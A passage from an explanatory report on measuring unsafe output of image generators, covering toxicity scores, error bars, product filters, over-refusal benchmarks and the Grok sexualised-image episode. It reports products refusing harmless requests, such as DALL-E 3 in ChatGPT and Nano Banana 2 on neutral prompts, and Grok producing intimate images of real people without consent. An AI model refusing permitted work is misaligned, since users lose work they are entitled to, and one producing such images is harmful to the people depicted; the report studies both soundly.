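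| Stable Diffusion | 23.3% | 80.1 | −19.0 |

Every model's score drops by roughly 80 to 100 points from toxic to provocative prompts. Most of that drop comes from the prompts themselves, because provocative prompts have low text scores by definition. Wang and colleagues conclude from CLIP-GEN's score of 1.2 that the model reduces toxicity to some extent, but the sign of such a small number depends on how the two kinds of classifier are scaled. The order of the models is more informative, and on provocative prompts it matches the order by TP exactly.

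On toxic prompts, TP nearly triples from the lowest model to the highest, while WInToRe varies by only 2 points. One reason is that most of the images are harmless, so average toxicity is low for every model. Another is that Wang and colleagues averaged the scores from their three image classifiers. The overall WInToRe scores are almost exactly the averages of the separate scores for pornography, violence and blood, so a picture that is certainly pornographic but contains no violence or blood counts as only one-third toxic. TP, by contrast, seems to count a prompt if any of the three classifiers flags an image. If Wang and colleagues had added the three scores instead of averaging them, the gap between CogView2 and LAFITE would have been about 6 points.

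WInToRe also obscures the relative difference between models, because Wang and colleagues do not give the mean input score. If that score were 84%, LAFITE's average output toxicity would be 4.7%, nearly twice CogView2's 2.6%. If it were 90%, LAFITE's would be 10.7%, only about a quarter higher than CogView2's 8.6%. Reporting the mean input and output scores separately would show the actual relative difference.

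Among the image-to-text models, CLIP-ViL wrote a toxic caption for 0.7% of the pictures and OFA for 3.4%, but OFA has the better WInToRe, 90.2 against 89.0. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that WInToRe reveals hidden toxicity in CLIP-ViL. Both models captioned the same pictures, so CLIP-ViL's captions must have had slightly higher toxicity scores on average, though few reached 0.5. The difference could come from mildly offensive captions, or from harmless ones that the Perspective API scored at 0.06 instead of 0.04. Reading a sample of CLIP-ViL's captions with scores between 0.05 and 0.5 would show which it is.

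### How precise is a score?

A test covers only some of the prompts that people might write and some of the images that a model might generate, so every score has a sampling error. For a share $\hat q$ based on $n$ independent outputs, the usual standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n}}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. With one image for each of 10,000 prompts and an unsafe rate of 16.6%, the interval is about ±0.7 percentage points.

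Ten images from one prompt are not independent tests, because the prompt affects all of them. A prompt for a battlefield may produce mostly violent images, while a prompt for a teapot will probably produce none. If all ten images from each prompt always got the same verdict, 1,000 images from 100 prompts would contain no more information than 100 images, one from each prompt.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language model tests, separates the two sources of error. For a yes-or-no judge and $K$ outputs per prompt, the variance (the squared standard error) is

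$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat q)=\frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{K}\right)$$

More outputs per prompt reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both. In Miller's example, the risk per prompt is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Generating ten outputs per prompt instead of one then cuts the variance to 40% of its original value. Using ten times as many prompts, with one output each, requires the same total number of outputs but cuts the variance to 10%.

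Researchers can estimate the standard error by calculating the unsafe share for each prompt and dividing the standard deviation of these shares by $\sqrt N$. Related prompts, such as several wordings of one request, belong in a single cluster. Miller found that accounting for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading test.

The same mistake affects results on image generators. Friedrich and colleagues generated 16 images for each of 256 prompts and report an unsafe rate of 15.6% ± 1.1 points. That interval assumes that all 4,096 images are independent. Their counts of prompts that never, sometimes or always produced unsafe images imply an interval of at least ±2.5 points when the rate is generalized to other prompts. The estimate is therefore no more precise than one from about 800 images, each from a separate prompt.

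In the Chinese test by Leng and colleagues, which used 30 prompts with ten images each, Janus averaged an unsafe score of 18.3%, with a standard deviation of 18 points between prompts. This gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±6.4 points, compared with ±4.4 if the 300 images are treated as independent. VILA-U's score of 24.3% is therefore not clearly higher.

The usual formula fails altogether when nothing is flagged. Both diffusion models in that test scored exactly 0, which gives a standard error of 0 and an interval with no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that such intervals are also too narrow in less extreme cases. In their simulations with 100 test questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Miller recommends the usual formula in general. Bowyer and colleagues accept it for tests with thousands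 of questions but not for those with fewer than a few hundred, where they prefer Bayesian methods or the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat q+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

For 0 unsafe prompts out of 30, this interval runs from 0% to 11%. The Chinese test result is therefore consistent with up to one prompt in nine producing an unsafe image at least once in ten tries.

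The Wilson interval is also useful for harmless prompts, where unsafe images are rare. Friedrich and colleagues' seven models each produced between 5 and 15 flagged images from 1,000 safe prompts. The interval is 0.2% to 1.2% for 5 flagged images and 0.7% to 2.1% for 12, so the two intervals overlap.

The Wilson formula assumes independent outputs, so it works for one output per prompt, or for TP, where each prompt counts once. For the plain share with several outputs per prompt, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model in which each group of related questions has its own success rate. In their simulations with few questions, even Miller's adjustment for clusters gave intervals that were too narrow.

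### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same prompts, researchers can subtract one model's result from the other's for each prompt and calculate the standard error of these differences. Prompts that are risky for both models then no longer add noise to the comparison. If the results of two equally variable models have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference. (Miller says that it falls by a third in such a case, but his own formula gives a half.)

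This matters for some of the smaller gaps reported for image generators. Stable Diffusion's TP on the toxic prompts is 0.4 points higher than CLIP-GEN's, but each figure has an interval of about ±0.6 points. The separate results therefore do not establish which model is worse, though a prompt-by-prompt comparison might. Likewise, Friedrich and colleagues used the same 256 prompts before and after removing the "unsafe direction" from the text encoding. Their separate intervals cannot rule out a small effect that paired differences would reveal.

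These intervals describe how much one finished model's score would change with different prompts and random noise. They don't cover the judge's errors or the variation between training runs.

### What recent studies report

Image studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly use the plain share, under various names. Friedrich and colleagues call it the unsafe rate. Leng and colleagues' average unsafe score equals the plain share because every prompt has the same number of images.

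*Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports an "inappropriate probability" for each subject in I2P. With one safety method applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4, it averaged 11% but ranged from 4% to 23%, so the average alone would have hidden a rate about twice as high for the worst subject. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, use the same term for a test with one image per prompt, where TP and the plain share are identical. They also report an expected maximum over batches of 25 images.

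Schramowski and colleagues introduced the second score, a version of EMT for images that takes the maximum over 25 different prompts instead of 25 outputs from one prompt. A single risky prompt in a batch can then determine the result, so the score is not comparable with a language model's EMT.

Research on text still uses the scores from 2020. *UniDetox* (2025), which presents a method for making language models less toxic, reports EMT and TP with 25 continuations per prompt. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) also reports both, but describes TP (toxicity probability) as the average toxicity score across outputs, in percent. The two definitions give 50% and 30% in the invented example, so studies need to print the formula as well as the name.

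The plain share is the best main figure for most purposes, because it doesn't depend on $K$ and is easy to understand. Studies should report it separately for harmless and toxic prompts, with an interval that treats the prompt, not the image, as the unit. TP at a stated $K$ and the shares of prompts that never, sometimes and always failed are useful additions, because they show whether the risk is concentrated in a few prompts. If the judge gives graded scores, reporting the mean input and output scores side by side is more informative than combining them into a single WInToRe.

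Readers also need to know the judge, the threshold, the number of prompts, and the number of outputs per prompt. The most useful thing to publish is the file of individual scores, with one row per output and a label identifying its prompt. Other researchers could then calculate every score described here, for any threshold and any smaller $K$, and compare a new model with an old one prompt by prompt.

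## From models to products: filters, refusals and images in circulation

Researchers usually test image generators with their external filters switched off, as Leng and colleagues did, but most people use finished products. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes the checks in one of them. Classifiers first examine the request, and the product refuses it if it seems to break the rules. A second model checks any photographs the user uploads, and then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Some products also rewrite prompts. DALL-E 3 does this automatically (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, *OVERT*, 2025), so the image generator may never receive the user's own words.

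These steps usually make a product's unsafe rate lower than its model's. Photo editing can raise it, because it lets users turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a sexual image.

### The chain from request to picture

A user sees an unsafe picture only if the model generates one and every check misses it. For a product that checks both prompts and images, the probability is

$$\Pr[\text{shown}]=\Pr[U]\times\Pr[M_I\mid U]\times\Pr[M_P\mid U,M_I]$$

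$M_P$ means that the prompt check misses the request, $U$ that the model generates an unsafe image, and $M_I$ that the image check misses that image. The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability applies only to the cases that remain after the previous step.

OpenAI published enough figures to fill in the formula. The company generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, then determined which checks would have stopped them. An automated grader found that 685 images broke OpenAI's rules. The image check missed 87 of these, and the prompt check missed 27 of the 87:

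$$\frac{685}{3112}\times\frac{87}{685}\times\frac{27}{87}=0.220\times0.127\times0.310\approx0.87\%$$

The unsafe rate was therefore 22% without the checks and 0.9% with them.

The two checks tend to miss the same images. The prompt check caught 78% of the cases that the image check caught, but only 69% of those that the image check missed, probably because some requests are ambiguous in both words and pictures. The prompt check missed 22.8% of all 685 cases. Using that figure instead of the 31.0% miss rate for cases the image check missed would predict 20 unsafe images getting past both checks instead of 27. A third filter would therefore help less than its own detection rate suggests.

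ChatGPT Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, in which the system reasons before it generates an image and often turns a forbidden request into a safe picture. Only 6.7% of the images in this mode broke the rules, but the checks caught 87.5% of them, compared with 96.1% in standard mode. The final unsafe rate was 0.84%, almost the same as in standard mode. The reasoning had probably removed the obvious cases, leaving the checks with harder ones. A filter's detection rate therefore depends on the model it is paired with.

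Both final rates also depend on OpenAI's grader. If the grader and the image check miss the same kinds of pictures, those pictures count as safe and the true rates are higher than reported.

A weak filter may hardly change how often a model's harmful images get through. Cheng and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with a filter that mainly detects sexual content. It blocked only 16.5% of the images from harmful sexual prompts, and about 60% of those prompts still produced a harmful image that passed the filter.

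### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* includes a table of results by category for prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The table covers Sunburst, one of the product's two models.

| Kind of prompt | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence or gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
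| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0% |
| Violent and non-violent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

In the product, most prompts for violence or hate produced a picture that OpenAI's grader rated safe, while nine out of ten sexual prompts produced no picture. Safety for sexual prompts therefore depends almost entirely on blocking. If the filters failed, sexual images would probably increase the most.

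Some of the percentages rest on very few images. The figures for sexual prompts are consistent with a set of 193, in which 0.52% would be a single picture. Those for extremism are consistent with a set of 39, and zero failures in 39 tries are compatible with a true rate of up to 9%. OpenAI reports that neither new model differs from Images 2.0 by a statistically significant amount in unsafe pictures shown.

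Results from different system cards are not comparable either. Images 2.0 has an unsafe rate of 1.64% in the newer card, almost twice the 0.87% in its own card. The prompts, the safeguards or the grading must have changed, so a lower figure in a later card would not by itself show progress.

Neither card gives the share of harmless requests that the product blocks. Without that figure, readers cannot tell how much usefulness OpenAI gave up for safety, since a product that refused everything would have an unsafe rate of zero.

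### Refusals of harmless requests

Cheng and colleagues built OVERT to measure such wrongful refusals in image generators. They used a language model to write prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a scene of destruction in a video game. They removed prompts that the same model classified as harmful and kept those that another model, Chameleon, tended to refuse. This left 4,600 prompts in nine categories. They used 1,800 of these for the main test and wrote harmful counterparts to nearly all of the 1,800.

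The table shows how often each product refused harmless prompts, and how often a harmful prompt led to a refusal or a harmless picture.

| Product | Harmless prompts refused | Harmless sexual prompts refused | Harmless violence prompts refused | Safe outcome on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 36.5% | 34.0% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.0% | 86.5% | 62.2% |
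| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 68.0% | 32.5% | 57.5% |
| DALL-E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 34.0% | 15.0% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 7.5% | 1.5% | 19.5% |

DALL-E 3 refused almost three times as many harmless prompts in ChatGPT as through the API, the interface for software developers. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI used the same filters in both but set them more strictly for the general public.

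Products that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two, apparently calculated across products and groups of categories. The correlation is 0.70 for the five overall averages in the table. The main exception is DALL-E 3 through the API, which was safer than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro and refused fewer harmless prompts. Better filters can therefore improve safety and reduce refusals of harmless prompts at the same time.

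Some refusals seem to depend more on particular words than on meaning. For prompts about illegal activities, DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts but 67% of the harmful ones. For FLUX1.1 Pro, the figures were 72.5% and 58.4%.

Cheng and colleagues also had a language model rephrase the harmless prompts. In ChatGPT, this reduced refusals of prompts about illegal activities from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rephrased prompts kept the original meaning. Rephrasing can therefore hide a wrongful refusal, because the user gets a different picture from the one they requested.

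These rates are far higher than ordinary users would encounter, because Cheng and colleagues chose prompts that look suspicious. Some of the refusals may also have been justified. Human reviewers found that up to 8% of the supposedly harmless prompts in a category were harmful. Three AI judges classified between 5% and 11% of the results as harmful, depending on the product.

More recent products still differ widely in how often they return no picture. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, and for 44.0% of those about race. GPT Image 2 returned none for 0.3% of requests. For some neutral prompts, including one about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people, Nano Banana 2 returned no picture in any of three attempts.

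Yet Nano Banana 2 refused only 3.0% of the prompts in the test by Zhu and colleagues, all of which had a harmful purpose, such as fabricating evidence. The 11 generators in that test refused 2.45% on average. The two studies may have used different settings, and the 21.2% may include technical failures, which Zhu and colleagues counted separately. Even so, the contrast suggests that Google's safeguards react more to sensitive subjects than to harmful purposes.

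Refusals like these also distort other measurements. The average bias score for Nano Banana 2 covers only the prompts for which it produced a picture, so it is not directly comparable with the scores of generators that produced pictures for nearly all the prompts.

### Rates and counts

An unsafe rate measures how often a product fails, but the number of unsafe images also depends on how many images people make. A product with an unsafe rate of 0.1% would produce 100,000 unsafe images if people made 100 million images with it, while a product with a rate of 5% would produce 500 if they made 10,000.

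According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. The 1.09% from the system card can't be applied to that total, because the test used only prompts designed to cause trouble. If we assume that one request in a thousand resembles those prompts, about 44,000 unsafe pictures a week would get through, not counting any that came from harmless prompts. The estimate rises or falls in proportion to that assumed rate.

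### Grok and pictures of real people

Grok is a chatbot that answers questions and edits pictures in public on the social network X. Companies controlled by Elon Musk own both. According to a lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), Grok's image generation and editing features became available to all users in December 2025. A user could reply to someone else's photograph and ask Grok to change the person's clothes, and the result appeared in the same public conversation.

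*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) dates the surge to December 31, when Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. From then until January 8, Grok's account posted over 4.4 million images, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days. Total volume rose 14-fold, so the number of sexualised images would have risen as much even if their share had stayed the same.

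A public backlash followed within days. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok's account that acknowledged "lapses in safeguards". The chatbot writes posts on that account, so this was not necessarily a company statement. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, and other countries opened or widened investigations.

On January 8, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. About a week later, it announced that the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikini images but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app or website.

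### How researchers counted the pictures

Three groups measured how many of the pictures were sexualised during the surge or just before it. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted over eight days. Bouchaud used one of Google's Gemini models to record whether each image showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, and whether the clothing was minimal, such as underwear or a bikini. A manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions. The report gives no total for X as a whole.

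Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images for The New York Times. They used one AI model to identify images of women and another to classify those images as sexual or not. The reporters checked a selection by hand and applied a cautious estimate of the share of sexual images of women to all 4.4 million images.

According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok publicly posted over 11 days and used AI to help classify them. A picture counted as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

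| Study | Period | What it counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | people in minimal clothing | 53% | none |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | sexualised images of women | at least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 3.0 million |

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's figures, which make it possible to retrace the calculation. The group classified 12,995 of its 20,000 images as sexualised and multiplied that share by the total:

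$$\frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000}\times4.62\text{ million}\approx3.00\text{ million}$$

If the sample was random, the sampling error is only about 30,000 images in either direction. The definition matters far more, because the Times counted only women and CCDH counted everyone, which may explain much of the gap between their estimates of 1.8 and 3.0 million. TechSpot reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh put the share of sexualised images at 85%.

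Estimates for children are less precise because they rest on few images. In its sample of 20,000 images, CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children and extrapolated to a total of 23,338. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing in a sample of the same size. The two studies covered different days and used different criteria, and both had to guess ages from appearance. Bouchaud's lower share would still amount to about 7,000 images among 4.6 million.

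The totals support the conclusion that Grok posted a very large number of sexualised images on X. They do not show how many of these images were made without consent, because CCDH's definition also covers pictures of consenting adults in swimsuits and of invented people. They also do not show how many people were affected, since one person may appear in many pictures. The totals exclude everything users made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

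Bouchaud's data offer some indirect evidence about consent. When users mentioned Grok in a reply, they were replying to someone else's post 97.5% of the time. That figure covers all such mentions, though, and perhaps only a quarter of them were requests for a picture.

The counts also do not measure how likely Grok is to produce toxic content from harmless prompts, because many users had explicitly asked for sexualised pictures. The high shares reflect both what people requested and what the safeguards allowed.

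### After the restrictions

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a later study, addressed consent more directly. It sampled public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27, 2026, using ten research accounts to visit Grok's replies page at random times and collect the latest conversations, about 2 million in total. Grok had produced a picture in 51,477 of them, and the pictures were still available in 50,041.

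The AI model Qwen3.5 flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for an intimate image of a real person and received one. A researcher reviewed all of them and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05%. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding them lowers the rate to 2.94%.

The 65% and 3% rates measure different things, so they do not show that the restrictions cut the rate. CCDH counted any sexualised picture, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests for intimate images of real people that Grok fulfilled. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions and do not claim that the rate rose or fell, but their results show that Grok still produced such pictures after the restrictions.

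The 3% rate could be too low. Fontana and colleagues consider missed cases rare because Qwen3.5 found more than 98% of the true cases in a test of 200 conversations. But the model had flagged half of those conversations, compared with only about 5% of the full set. Based on the reported figures, it seems to have missed roughly one case among the 100 unflagged conversations. If 1% of all 47,398 unflagged conversations were missed cases, there would be about 470 more cases, and the rate would be 4%. The rate can't be corrected precisely from only one missed case.

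The rate is also uncertain because 1,436 pictures were unavailable, and users or X may have deleted some of them for being abusive. If all of them had been intimate images of real people, the rate would be nearly 6%.

The nine most active of the 839 users accounted for 20% of the 1,526 cases of abuse. Suspending frequent offenders could prevent a substantial share of cases, though 669 users appeared only once in the sample. About 81% of the people depicted looked female. Fontana and colleagues classify 23% as private individuals, but this figure is rough because the model assigned the correct public role in only 52% of the cases they checked.

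### The lawsuits

On November 23, 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX and Grok's developer, SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI, formerly xAI), under consumer protection law. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, wrote that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". The state argues that the companies deliberately left out industry-standard safeguards to attract users to a lagging product.

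As evidence of intent, Virginia cites the marketing of a "spicy mode" for nudity and Grok's published system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the chatbot. The prompt included an instruction to "assume good intent" and placed few limits on sexual content. Virginia also argues that restricting image generation to paying users made the abuse profitable, and that X misled the public in January about its new protections, since Grok's app and website could still produce such pictures.

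SpaceXSI replied that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It said it promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it takes action against their accounts and notifies the police.

The image counts cannot show whether the weak safeguards were deliberate, because a careless company could have produced the same numbers. The system prompt and marketing are more relevant to intent, and internal documents could be more relevant still. Fontana and colleagues' study is evidence about whether the new protections worked. It found that intimate images of real people continued to appear in public conversations weeks after X announced the protections, but it does not show how many would have appeared without them.

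Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law, plus any profits from the alleged violations, and Rankin reports that Oregon has made a similar request. Virginia will have to prove the number of violations at trial. It cannot use CCDH's figure of 3 million, which covers users worldwide and includes pictures that may have been lawful.
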